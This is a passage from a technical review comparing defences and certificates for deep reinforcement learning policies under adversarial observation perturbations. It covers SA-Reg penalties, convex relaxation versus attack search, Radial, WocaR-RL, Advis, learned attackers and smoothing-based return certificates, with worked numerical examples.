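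The fifth attack combines robust Sarsa with MAD. It gave the lowest listed score for the ordinary Humanoid policy, 884, although the Sarsa attack without the penalty had reached 716. The published scores are therefore only upper limits on the reward under the worst possible attack. In 2026, Andam and colleagues used attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which provide a further test.

### PPO

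The table gives the reward under the strongest of the five attacks, with the unattacked reward in brackets. "Search" means that SGLD estimated the penalty during training.

| Task | Radius | Ordinary PPO | Search | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 734 (3,168) | 1,403 (3,523) | 1,224 (3,704) |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 914 (4,620) | 2,468 (4,912) | 2,076 (4,487) |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 884 (5,271) | 6,074 (6,624) | 4,690 (6,401) |

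Both versions of the penalty helped on every task, and search always helped more than relaxation. On Humanoid, the policy trained with search kept 92 percent of its reward when attacked, compared with 73 percent for relaxation and 17 percent for ordinary PPO.

Rewards vary a lot between episodes. On Walker2d, the standard deviation was 1,205 for search and 667 for relaxation. With 50 episodes each, the difference of 392 between the averages is about twice its standard error, so it could be partly luck. The difference of 1,384 on Humanoid is about six standard errors. The difference of 179 on Hopper is smaller but also clear, because both standard deviations were close to 50.

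These calculations compare individual networks, and another training run with the same settings could produce a better or worse one. A reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues objected that the submitted version did not show how results varied across training runs. The published version adds results from at least 15 runs for each method and task. The median and both quartiles of the reward under attack were higher for penalised policies than for ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that search outperforms relaxation for PPO.

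The ranking also depends on the attack. Under MAD, which targets the action change that the penalty limits, the Hopper policy trained with relaxation earned a reward of 3,443, compared with 2,997 for the one trained with search. Under Robust Sarsa, the policy trained with search earned more.

If a loose bound flattened the relaxation-trained policies, they should earn less than the search-trained ones when there is no attack. They earned less on Walker2d and Humanoid, by about 425 and 223 points, but they earned 181 points more on Hopper, so flattening does not explain the Hopper result.

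Training can also use search without adding a penalty. Zhang and colleagues attacked the agent's observations in 50 or 100 percent of training steps and had PPO learn from them. The resulting Hopper policies earned only 174 and 6 points, respectively, even without an attack. This method used the weak critic attack, so the results are not directly comparable with those of the SGLD penalty, but they show that training on perturbed observations can prevent an agent from learning the task.

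### DDPG

For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues trained 11 agents per method and task and reported the one with the median reward under its strongest attack. Reporting the median agent makes an unusually good or bad training run less likely to decide the comparison.

| Task | Radius | Ordinary DDPG | Search | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.2 | 142 (1,487) | 2,007 (2,186) | 1,820 (2,254) |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 606 (3,302) | 1,609 (3,068) | 1,202 (3,128) |
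| InvertedPendulum | 0.3 | 92 (1,000) | 423 (1,000) | 1,000 (1,000) |
| Reacher | 1.5 | −27.9 (−4.4) | −12.1 (−5.4) | −12.4 (−5.2) |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 790 (1,870) | 1,210 (3,318) | 1,986 (4,540) |

Search did better on Ant and Hopper, and relaxation did better on InvertedPendulum and Walker2d. The two nearly tied on Reacher. The difference on Ant is only about 1.4 standard errors, so Hopper is the only clear win for search.

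On Walker2d, the relaxation-trained policy's reward had a standard deviation of 1,993, slightly more than its average. The policy must have walked well in some episodes and failed early in others. Its lead over the search-trained policy also depends on a single attack. The critic attack reduced the search-trained policy's reward to 1,210, but the next strongest attack left it at 1,933, only 53 points below the relaxation-trained policy's score. There is no reason to discard the critic attack, but the result depends on how good the critic from each training run happened to be.

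The InvertedPendulum result is more reliable. The relaxation-trained policy earned the full 1,000 points in every episode under all five attacks. Even without the critic attack, the search-trained policy's score fell to 724. The relaxation-trained policy's certified action change was only about a fifth smaller than that of ordinary DDPG, so it did not earn its full score by barely moving.

### DQN

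The Atari experiments used PGD instead of SGLD for the search, and the test attack was ten-step PGD with a radius of 1/255. The certification rates given earlier were all higher for the relaxation-trained networks. The table compares the rewards.

| Game | Search, unattacked | Search, attacked | Relaxation, unattacked | Relaxation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
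| Freeway | 33.9 | 23.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,245 | 1,006 | 1,235 | 1,232 |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 | 20,402 | 44,638 | 44,732 |

Under attack, the network trained with convex relaxation scored higher in every game except Pong, where both networks earned the maximum. In RoadRunner it scored over 24,000 points higher, with standard deviations of about 8,000 for each network. Zhang and colleagues report repeated training runs for PPO and DDPG but not for DQN, so we can't tell from the table how often another run would reverse the ranking.

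The search-trained networks lost reward when attacked with the same general kind of search used in training, including 40 percent in RoadRunner. The training search maximised the lead of another action over the original choice, while the test attack maximised a cross-entropy loss, so the attack could find perturbations that training had missed. The penalty may also have been too weak to protect the networks against all the harmful perturbations that training did find.

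In Freeway, a loose bound may have reduced the reward earned without an attack. The relaxation-trained network scored exactly 30 in every episode, attacked or not, which is about 4 points below the search-trained network's average without an attack. If an adversary attacks a share p of the episodes, the search-trained network averages 33.9 − 10.2p, so it scores higher on average as long as p is below about 38 percent.

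That drawback may be avoidable. Zhang and colleagues also list a Freeway network that Fischer, Mirman and Vechev trained by imitation learning with a certified defence. It scored 32.9 without an attack and 32.5 under a weaker, four-step attack. The same method did much worse in BankHeist and RoadRunner.

The DQN penalty may suit relaxation better than the penalties for continuous actions. Once the certified lead reaches the margin c, any remaining looseness in the bound has no effect, whereas the PPO and DDPG penalties stay positive until the certified action change is zero. Images also have far more coordinates than robot states, so a ten-step search can more easily miss harmful perturbations. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

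### Why the radius grows during training

Zhang and colleagues raised the radius gradually with both search and relaxation. For DDPG and DQN, they first trained without the penalty. DDPG then reached the full radius within 500,000 steps and kept it for another 500,000. DQN took 4 million steps to reach it, so only the last 8 percent of training used the full radius.

This kind of schedule gives the agent time to learn the task. A policy that ignores its observation has zero penalty at any radius, and at the start of training, the agent may learn such a policy more easily than it learns to walk. A small radius weakens the incentive to ignore the observation, because when the action change is proportional to the radius, a tenth of the radius gives a hundredth of the KL penalty.

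Relaxation can also give loose bounds, but CROWN's relative error is small when the box is small, so its early gradients mostly reflect real action changes. By the time the box is large, training has begun to shape the network so that the bounds stay tight.

Evidence from classifier training supports raising the radius gradually. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the original IBP method raised the radius over hundreds of passes through the data to keep training stable. Shi and colleagues later shortened this phase with normalisation layers, a special weight initialisation and an additional regulariser. Training at a larger radius than the test radius can also help, but Zhang and colleagues used the same final radius for both.

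### Tighter relaxations can train worse classifiers

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter relaxations trained worse networks, which suggests that looseness is not the main problem with training on an upper bound. They trained the same digit classifier with each of five relaxations, then used the same relaxation to measure how many test images could be certified at a radius of 0.3. The tightness score is the area under the curve of certified share against radius for an ordinarily trained network, so a higher score means a tighter relaxation.

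| Relaxation | Tightness score | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

They found the same pattern across four image datasets, except that CROWN-IBP certified slightly more than IBP (41.1 versus 40.4 percent) on a fully connected network for pictures of clothing.

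A better optimiser could remove the paradox. If one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, it certifies every image that the looser one certifies for a given network. The best network for the looser relaxation therefore scores at least as well with the tighter one, and the tighter one's own best network scores at least as well as that. Jovanović and colleagues prove this. Since hBox is strictly tighter than IBP but still gave a worse result, gradient descent must have failed to find the networks that hBox could certify.

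One reason, as Jovanović and colleagues show, is that some bounds jump as the network's parameters change. In the two-neuron policy, for instance, a tiny change in the constants switched CROWN's lower slope and raised its bound from 2 to almost 3. The gradient on either side does not reflect the jump, so a small training step can make the certified bound much worse. The hBox relaxation also jumps, because it uses an interval for an undecided neuron and switches to the exact formula once the neuron is always on.

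Fast-Lin has no such jumps, but its bounds depend on the weights in a complicated way, which Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity. They shift the first-layer weights by a distance δ along the gradient and examine how the output bounds change with δ. With IBP, the bounds are piecewise linear in δ. In Fast-Lin and CROWN, the slope u/(u − l) of each bounding line is a ratio of quantities that depend on δ, and later layers combine many such ratios. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers and 64 neurons in every layer, the paper's formula gives a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 24,576. For CROWN-IBP, the limit is 8,256. The degrees may be far lower in actual networks, but complicated functions tend to have more local optima where gradient descent can stop.

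A controlled experiment by Jovanović and colleagues supports this explanation. They widened every IBP interval by ω before each ReLU, which makes the bounds looser but keeps them continuous. At ω = 1, this reduced the certified share from about 85 to 80 percent. They also tested strictly tighter variants, in which the extra width jumped between 0 and ω as the weights changed. With few jumps, the certified share was slightly higher, at 81.8 percent, but with the most jumps it fell to 57 percent. Tighter bounds therefore help, but discontinuities in the loss can outweigh the benefit.

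*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* notes that the paradox applies to accuracy on unperturbed images as well as certified accuracy. IBP gives better results on both, although its looser bounds should restrict the network more. The paper proposes smoothing the loss so that gradient descent can make use of tight relaxations.

Mixing relaxations during training is another way to avoid the problem. Jovanović and colleagues report that starting with CROWN-IBP and gradually moving to IBP often works better than IBP alone. Zhang and colleagues trained their policies with a similar mixture, so the poor results for pure CROWN do not apply directly to those policies.

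### Losses that combine search and relaxation

Newer methods for classifiers use both an attack and a relaxation in the same loss. The simplest is MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024:

loss = α · (loss from IBP) + (1 − α) · (loss at the input found by the attack)

The same formula could apply to action divergence. If a search finds a divergence of 0.08 and relaxation certifies an upper bound of 0.5, α = 0.1 gives 0.122. The true maximum lies between 0.08 and 0.5, but it could be above or below 0.122, so the mixed value is not a bound.

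SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two differently. It uses PGD to find a harmful input, then uses IBP to bound the output over a small box near that input, inside the original box. In the earlier two-neuron policy, the largest mean action is 2, and IBP over the whole box gives an upper bound of 2.5. Suppose PGD finds the worst input, (0.5, 1), and the small box has a radius of 0.2. The small box is then centred at (0.5, 0.8) so that it stays inside the original box, and IBP gives an upper bound of 2.2. If a weak search stops at (0, 0.289) instead, IBP over the small box gives about 1.19, well below the true maximum.

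A policy trained without a valid bound can still be proved robust afterwards. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains that mixed losses produce networks that perform better on ordinary inputs and can be verified more often by branch and bound. Because the verifier supplies the guarantee after training, the training loss only needs to produce a network that it can verify.

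The 2026 comparison by Kaulen and colleagues suggests that newer methods improved on older ones by less than earlier papers reported. Most of those papers had reported a single setting per method, often tuned by hand. Kaulen and colleagues instead used an automated search to find many settings for each method and compared the methods' Pareto fronts, which contain the settings where no other setting improves ordinary or certified accuracy without reducing the other. Many of the new settings beat the published ones on both measures. No method was best throughout. SABR generally did better where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certified results. The gains over older methods were especially small at larger perturbation radii.

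### What carries over to policies

The classifier results mostly measure how much a verifier can prove, while the 2020 policy experiments mainly measure reward under attack. The argument for relaxation is weaker when judged by performance under attack. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, even the best certified classifiers still have a worse trade-off between accuracy and robustness than classifiers trained against attacks. The PPO results fit this pattern, but in the Atari experiments relaxation gave both more certificates and higher rewards under attack.

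Training a policy also differs from training a classifier because a policy's actions determine which states it sees next, whereas a classifier sees the same images throughout. A penalty that makes a policy's actions less sensitive to its input early in training may therefore keep it from reaching states where a sharp response would earn more reward. The analysis of jumps and sensitivity covers ReLU networks, but many control policies use tanh. A mixed loss would be easy to add to PPO or DDPG, but the 2020 experiments used either search or relaxation in each run, so they did not test a mixture.

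In the tables above, a method wins if its reward is higher both with and without an attack, or higher on one and tied on the other. By this standard, search wins on Walker2d and Humanoid with PPO, while relaxation wins on InvertedPendulum and Walker2d with DDPG, and on RoadRunner. Pong is a tie, and in the other six cases each method is better on one measure. The advice to compare whole Pareto fronts applies here because a heavier penalty can lower ordinary reward in return for robustness, so a different penalty weight could change any of these results.

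A fair test would train policies with each method at several weights and repeat every setting. For one Atari game, testing both methods at three weights, with ten runs per weight, would take 60 training runs. Zhang and colleagues report 40 hours per run for search and 50 for relaxation, so the full test would take 2,700 hours, or almost four months, on one graphics card of the kind they used.

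## Whether action change is the right quantity to bound

In all the training comparisons so far, the quantity to reduce was the worst-case action divergence. Critics object that bounding the divergence in each state doesn't account for how much reward an attack removes, which depends on which actions change and in which states. Later researchers have therefore used the same certified action intervals to estimate lost reward, trained policies against learned attackers, or certified the return itself.

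### The case against action divergence

*Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a traveller who can cross a deep valley by a short, narrow bridge or by a large bridge on a slightly longer path. The narrow bridge may be better with clear vision, but the large bridge is better in fog because it carries no risk of a fall.

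Suppose the narrow bridge takes 20 steps and gives a reward of 10 on arrival, while the wide one takes 30 steps and gives 9. On both bridges, fog raises the chance of a wrong step from 0 to 0.02, so the total variation distance is 0.02 in every state. A wrong step on the narrow bridge is fatal, so the traveller gets across with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, and the average reward is 6.7. On the wide bridge the traveller corrects each wrong step, and the average reward stays close to 9. The average divergence is the same on both routes, so penalising it does not favour the wide bridge. A traveller who swerves constantly on the wide bridge has a much larger divergence and still arrives.

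Nakanishi and colleagues separate two sources of weakness: a network whose output is not smooth, and an environment where small errors lead to large losses. A penalty on action change addresses only the first. They attribute the 2020 policies' failure against later, stronger attacks to the lack of a practical adversary that plans for long-term reward.

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues allows for errors that add up over many steps, but it uses one constant for all states, so an error near a ledge gets the same weight as one in an open field.

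### Radial: the loss under worst-case action probabilities

Radial, which Oikarinen and colleagues proposed in 2021, takes into account whether each action was good or bad. PPO already estimates the advantage of every action it takes, which is the return that the action brings beyond the policy's average in that state. It then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the others. Radial adds a second copy of this loss with pessimistic probabilities. For a Gaussian policy, Andam and colleagues describe the calculation as follows:

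1. Compute the certified interval for the mean action by convex relaxation.
2. If the action taken had a positive advantage, place the mean at the point of the interval farthest from that action, which makes the action as unlikely as possible.
3. Otherwise place the mean at the nearest point, which makes the action as likely as possible.
4. Compute the PPO loss with these probabilities.

Suppose a policy has a standard deviation of 0.5, a mean action of 0.1 and a certified interval from −0.1 to 0.5, and the agent took the action 0.3. If the action's advantage was positive, Radial moves the mean to −0.1, and the action's probability density falls to 79 percent of its original value. If the advantage was negative, Radial moves the mean to 0.3, and the density rises to 108 percent. If the advantage was zero, the width of the interval does not affect the loss, so Radial does not penalize harmless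 action changes.

Radial still looks only one step ahead, because the advantage assumes that nobody attacks the agent afterwards. It also allows for a stronger adversary than any real one. In a single state, it may put the mean at one end of the interval for a good action and at the other end for a bad one, although a real adversary can show the agent only one observation.

According to Andam and colleagues, the original Radial code uses a different loss from the Radial paper. The code takes the minimum over the lowest, highest and unperturbed probabilities. Their own version follows the Radial paper.

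### WocaR-RL: a worst-case value over reachable actions

WocaR-RL (Liang and colleagues, 2022) looks further ahead by training an extra network Q̲(s, a). This network estimates the return after action a if an adversary attacks at every later step. Its training target is

reward + γ · min over â in A(s′) of Q̲(s′, â)

where s′ is the next state and A(s′) is the set of actions that some permitted observation can cause there. Convex relaxation supplies this set as a box of action intervals, and a gradient search looks for the worst action in the box. The policy then learns to prefer actions with a high Q̲ as well as a high advantage.

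The result is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the return under attack. The box may contain actions that no observation causes, which makes the estimate too low. The gradient search may miss the worst action in the box, which makes the estimate too high. The network also adds errors in both directions.

WocaR-RL also has a direct answer to the complaint that all states count equally. It multiplies the divergence penalty in each state by

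w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q̲(s, a)

On a ledge where V is 100 and the worst action reduces it to 0, the weight is 100. On open ground where the worst action reduces V from 100 to 98, the weight is 2. A KL divergence of 0.01 on the ledge therefore carries the same penalty as one of 0.5 on open ground. However, Andam and colleagues found that the released code does not implement these weights.

### Advis: reweighting recorded episodes

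Advis, from Andam and colleagues, needs no extra network. It uses importance sampling, a standard way to estimate one policy's return from episodes that another policy generated. Each recorded episode gets a weight, which is the product over its steps of

pessimistic probability of the action / probability when the agent took it

with the pessimistic probabilities taken from Radial. Episodes full of good actions lose weight and episodes full of bad ones gain it. Suppose two episodes have returns of 10 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and 1. The average return is 6 without an attack. The estimate under attack is (0.5 × 10 + 1 × 2)/2 = 3.5, or 7/1.5 ≈ 4.7 if one divides by the total weight instead of the number of episodes.

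Because the weights multiply, the estimate reflects accumulated errors but also becomes unstable. Ten good actions at 79 percent each leave a weight of about 0.09, and a hundred leave about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Andam and colleagues counter this by raising the radius slowly, using short windows of each episode and weighting each reward only by the actions that came before it. Training then maximises the estimated return under attack, penalises its distance from the ordinary return, or penalises only a shortfall. None of the three losses was best on every task.

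Andam and colleagues describe their estimates of worst-case performance as unbiased or consistent. That holds if the pessimistic probabilities form a valid policy, but they may not add up to 1. Suppose the interval extends one standard deviation on either side of the mean, and every action above the mean is good. The probabilities add up to about 1.058, and over 50 such steps the average weight grows to about 16 instead of staying at 1. Dividing by the total weight removes much of this error. In their tests, the estimators that do this generally produced more robust policies.

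A more basic limit is that all the episodes come from an agent that nobody attacked. If no recorded episode contains a fall, no choice of weights can show how bad a fall is.

### Training against learned attackers

Attack-driven methods collect those missing episodes. SA-ATLA, from the 2021 paper on learned adversaries, alternates between training the agent and training an attacker, a second agent that chooses the perturbed observations. In theory this can find the most damaging adversary, but the attacker has to choose a number for every state coordinate, and Humanoid has 376.

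PA-ATLA (Sun et al., 2022) simplifies the attacker's task. Its attacker picks a harmful action, which takes only 17 numbers for Humanoid, and then uses a gradient step to search for a permitted observation that pushes the policy towards that action. Neither method uses convex relaxation. Like SGLD, both protect the policy only against the attacks found during training.

Both methods also discard data quickly. Nakanishi and colleagues point out that the best attacker depends on the current policy, so episodes from an older policy cannot train it. They propose an attacker that needs no training episodes of its own. It draws several noisy observations from a distribution the user considers realistic, then picks one with probability proportional to exp(−Q/α), where Q is the estimated return of the resulting action. If two draws have Q values of 10 and 9 and α is 1, the attacker picks the worse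 one with probability 0.73. Its choice is nearly random when α is large and almost always the worst draw when α is small.

### Certificates on the return itself

Randomised smoothing bounds lost reward without bounding the network. The agent adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each observation before passing it to the policy. If an adversary shifts an observation by δ, the distribution of the noisy observation changes by a total variation distance of 2Φ(‖δ‖₂/(2σ)) − 1. This is the formula for two Gaussian action distributions, applied here to observations.

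Suppose the adversary shifts only the first observation. Everything that follows depends on the noisy observation in the same way as before, so the distribution of the return changes by no more, in total variation distance, than the distribution of the noisy observation does. With σ = 0.4 and a shift of length 0.1, that distance is about 0.1, so the expected loss is at most 10 if the return lies between 0 and 100. If the action distributions differed by 0.1 at every step, the corrected theorem would give a limit of 2,000 at γ = 0.99, because the distance counts again at each step.

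The guarantee is easier to obtain because these certificates assume a weaker adversary. They limit the combined size of all shifts in an episode, whereas B(s) allows a new perturbation of full size at every step. On Hopper, an adversary who shifts the observation to a corner of the 0.075 box at each of 1,000 steps produces a combined Euclidean length of about 7.9. Noise with σ = 0.4 certifies almost nothing against that. Reducing the total variation distance to 0.1 would take a σ of about 31 on normalised coordinates, which would leave almost no usable signal in the observation.

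*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) traces how such certificates developed. Kumar and colleagues certified the expected return in 2021. CROP (Wu and colleagues, 2022) added certificates for single actions and a search through the possible action changes. ReCePS (Mu and colleagues, 2024) finds a direct lower bound on the return by searching for the worst distribution of episodes within a fixed divergence of the unattacked distribution.

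The 2026 version replaces the expected return with a risk-sensitive measure:

(1/β) log E[exp(β · return)], with β below 0

For small β this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so variable returns score lower when β is negative. A policy whose return is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise has a mean of 9, but at β = −0.4 it scores about 5.4, less than a policy whose return is always 8.

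To compute the certificate, Li and colleagues use duality to turn the search over distributions into a maximisation over two numbers. They choose these numbers using a small sample of smoothed episodes, then run a larger sample and subtract a margin for sampling error, so the guarantee holds with 99 percent confidence. It covers ℓp budgets for finite p, but not the ℓ∞ box. Li and colleagues also assume that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues had shown that an adversary can be reduced to this form in their own setting.

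Their tests cover Lunar Lander, the pole-balancing task CartPole and a machine that needs timely repair. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certificates than ordinary ones, especially at larger budgets. The benefit ended when training became too cautious. In Lunar Lander, the certificates rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. Many of the larger budgets are hard to certify. With the Lunar Lander noise of 0.05, their ℓ1 formula gives a distance within a millionth of 1 at a budget of 0.5, half the largest budget tested.

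The repair task shows why caution helped. A repair costs 2 and a breakdown costs 5, and the agent repairs the machine once wear passes a threshold. Risk-averse training lowers the threshold, and Li and colleagues explain that this makes a wrong reading of the wear less likely to change the decision. In this task, at least, training on reward also reduced the change in action.

### The 2026 test against 2,328 attackers

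Andam and colleagues trained six kinds of robust PPO policy for 2 million steps each and tested them with three families of learned attacker. Robust Sarsa attackers learn a critic, SA-RL attackers output perturbed observations as in SA-ATLA, and PA-AD attackers choose harmful actions as in PA-ATLA. They trained 2,328 attackers per agent, using 776 combinations of training settings with three random seeds each. The table shows each policy's reward under its most damaging attacker, with its reward without an attack in brackets. SA-Reg is the divergence penalty of Zhang and colleagues.

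| Method | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 3,796 (4,903) | 1,129 (3,555) | 401 (6,129) |
| Radial | 4,028 (4,054) | 859 (3,487) | 543 (3,114) |
| WocaR-RL, without its divergence term | −89 (5,666) | 596 (3,317) | 185 (6,403) |
| SA-ATLA | 343 (5,401) | 869 (3,261) | 222 (6,132) |
| PA-ATLA | 1,934 (4,294) | 615 (3,106) | 1,624 (5,781) |
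| Advis | 4,111 (4,781) | 1,569 (2,600) | 2,155 (4,627) |

The critics' objection is strongest on Walker2d, where the SA-Reg policy lost 93 percent of its reward. But long-term planning alone did no better. WocaR-RL without the divergence term had the lowest score on every task, and SA-ATLA's score on HalfCheetah fell from 5,401 to 343 under the same type of attacker it had trained against.

Advis had the highest worst-case reward on all three tasks, but its unattacked reward was lower than SA-Reg's by about 27 percent on Hopper and 25 percent on Walker2d. Its lead on Walker2d also depends on a few attackers, since SA-Reg has the higher average reward when the average includes more than the worst 2 percent of attackers (about 47).

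This comparison comes from the paper that introduced Advis, and some of the set-up may have favoured that method. Each method's settings were chosen by its results against the same attackers that produced the final scores. The published search ranges gave Advis 135 combinations of settings and SA-Reg at most 72, so Advis had more chances of a lucky result. In smaller tests with a different training algorithm, A3C, and only robust Sarsa attackers, Advis again led on all three tasks, but on Hopper it scored 996 to SA-Reg's 992.

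The scores may also miss rare failures, because each one is an interquartile mean over 1,000 episodes, which leaves out the worst quarter. A robot that falls in 20 percent of its episodes under attack could score the same as one that never falls.

### Why attackers tuned on one agent fail on another

Andam and colleagues used so many attackers because the best settings for attacking one policy seldom work well on another. They ran 432 PA-AD configurations against each of six defences and found little overlap between the sets of strongest configurations (the top 5 percent, or about 22, for each defence). Testing a new defence with only a few settings from an earlier paper can therefore make it look stronger than it is.

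They document this effect but do not establish its cause. A likely reason is that the policy under attack is part of the attacker's learning environment, so a defence that changes how strongly the policy responds, or which errors make the robot fall, also changes the attacker's reward signal. A learning rate that works with frequent, large drops in reward may be too high or too low when drops are rare. Weak points also differ between networks, so an attacker has to learn them again for each one.

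Chance could explain part of the result. Training an attacker with a new seed can make the attack stronger or weaker, which would change the top 22 even if the settings were equally good against every defence. Comparing two sets of seeds on the same policy would show how large this effect is.

Averages over attackers can mislead too. In one comparison of five agents, both the mean and the median ranked an agent first even though some attackers reduced its reward to almost nothing. Random searches over fewer robust Sarsa settings, from 7 to 56, never found a stronger attack on PA-ATLA policies than the full grid did.

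### Why the divergence term comes back

The defence of action divergence is that estimates of lost reward still need it. Andam and colleagues derive a bound for Radial in which both appear. Let π′ be the attacked policy and A(s, a) the advantage of action a without an attack:

J(π) − J(π′) ≤ −1/(1−γ) · average of A(s, a) over the actions of π′ + 2γ max|A|/(1−γ)² · average TV

Both averages are over states that the unattacked agent visits. The advantage term measures how much worse the changed actions are in those states. An attacked agent also reaches other states, and the divergence term bounds the additional loss from visiting them.

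In the earlier ledge example, an attack makes the robot step off with probability 0.001. Stepping off has an advantage of −100, so the average advantage under attack in the worst state is 0.1 in size. The advantage term is therefore 100 × 0.1 = 10, close to the true loss of about 9.1. But the divergence term is 1,980, which makes the total far looser than the limit of 20 from the corrected original theorem. Almost all of the divergence term comes from one step in the proof, which replaces the 0.1 average with the largest advantage of any single action, 100. Without this replacement, the divergence term is about 2 and the whole bound is about 12, tighter than the original.

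The matching bound for WocaR-RL is weaker support. Its first term is the average worst-case advantage of the policy's own actions, with a minus sign, and its second is twice the original divergence bound. By a standard identity, which Andam and colleagues quote as a lemma, the first term equals minus the lost return. The inequality therefore reads

loss ≤ −loss + 2 × (original bound)

which is the original bound again. It gives no separate reason to train with the WocaR-RL term.

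The experiments are more convincing than this theorem. Andam and colleagues added the divergence penalty to Radial and WocaR-RL and tested the results against the same grid of attackers. They also let the weight of the penalty adapt during training. The user sets a tolerance, for instance that an attack may cost at most 20 percent of the return. After each batch of episodes, the weight λ changes by

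λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (bound on lost return − tolerated loss))

so it rises while the bound exceeds the tolerance and falls otherwise. A variant, RaC-Mono, instead requires that the return under attack never drop from one update to the next.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radial with divergence penalty | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL with divergence penalty | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
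| SA-Reg, adaptive weight | 4,802 | 1,074 | 3,866 |
| Radial with divergence penalty, adaptive weight | 3,728 | 1,487 | 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | 4,670 | 1,157 | 1,603 |

On Walker2d, SA-Reg, Radial and WocaR-RL each scored below 550 alone, while Radial and WocaR-RL each scored about 4,000 or more when combined with the SA-Reg penalty. Adding the penalty improved the worst-case reward of both methods on every task. These results support the critics' view that limiting action change is not enough on its own, but also the defenders' view that reward estimates work better when action change is limited too.

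The adaptive weight alone raised SA-Reg's score from 401 to 3,866 on Walker2d, so much of SA-Reg's failure there may have come from a poorly chosen fixed weight. On Hopper, the adaptive weight made little difference. On HalfCheetah, an adaptive weight lowered the score of Radial with the penalty.

The tolerance does not limit how much reward the finished policy can lose. On Hopper, adaptive Radial with a tolerance of 20 percent lost 43 percent of its reward under the most damaging attack, although the test counts undiscounted reward, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. The large constant makes the constraint very hard to meet. Even at 0.18, the best total variation distance certified in 2020, the bound for a return of 100 is 3,600, so tolerances of 10 and 50 percent should change λ at almost the same rate. Yet on HalfCheetah, adaptive Radial scored 888 under robust Sarsa attacks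 with a tolerance of 10 percent, 4,680 with 20 percent and 3,769 with 50 percent. Either these policies became far less sensitive than the 2020 ones, or much of the difference in scores comes from chance in training.

The two tables are comparable because both evaluations use the same attackers. Adding the divergence penalty to WocaR-RL moves it ahead of Advis on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, so Advis keeps the highest score only on Hopper. Andam and colleagues tested Advis without the penalty to isolate the effect of each method, so Advis could score higher with it.
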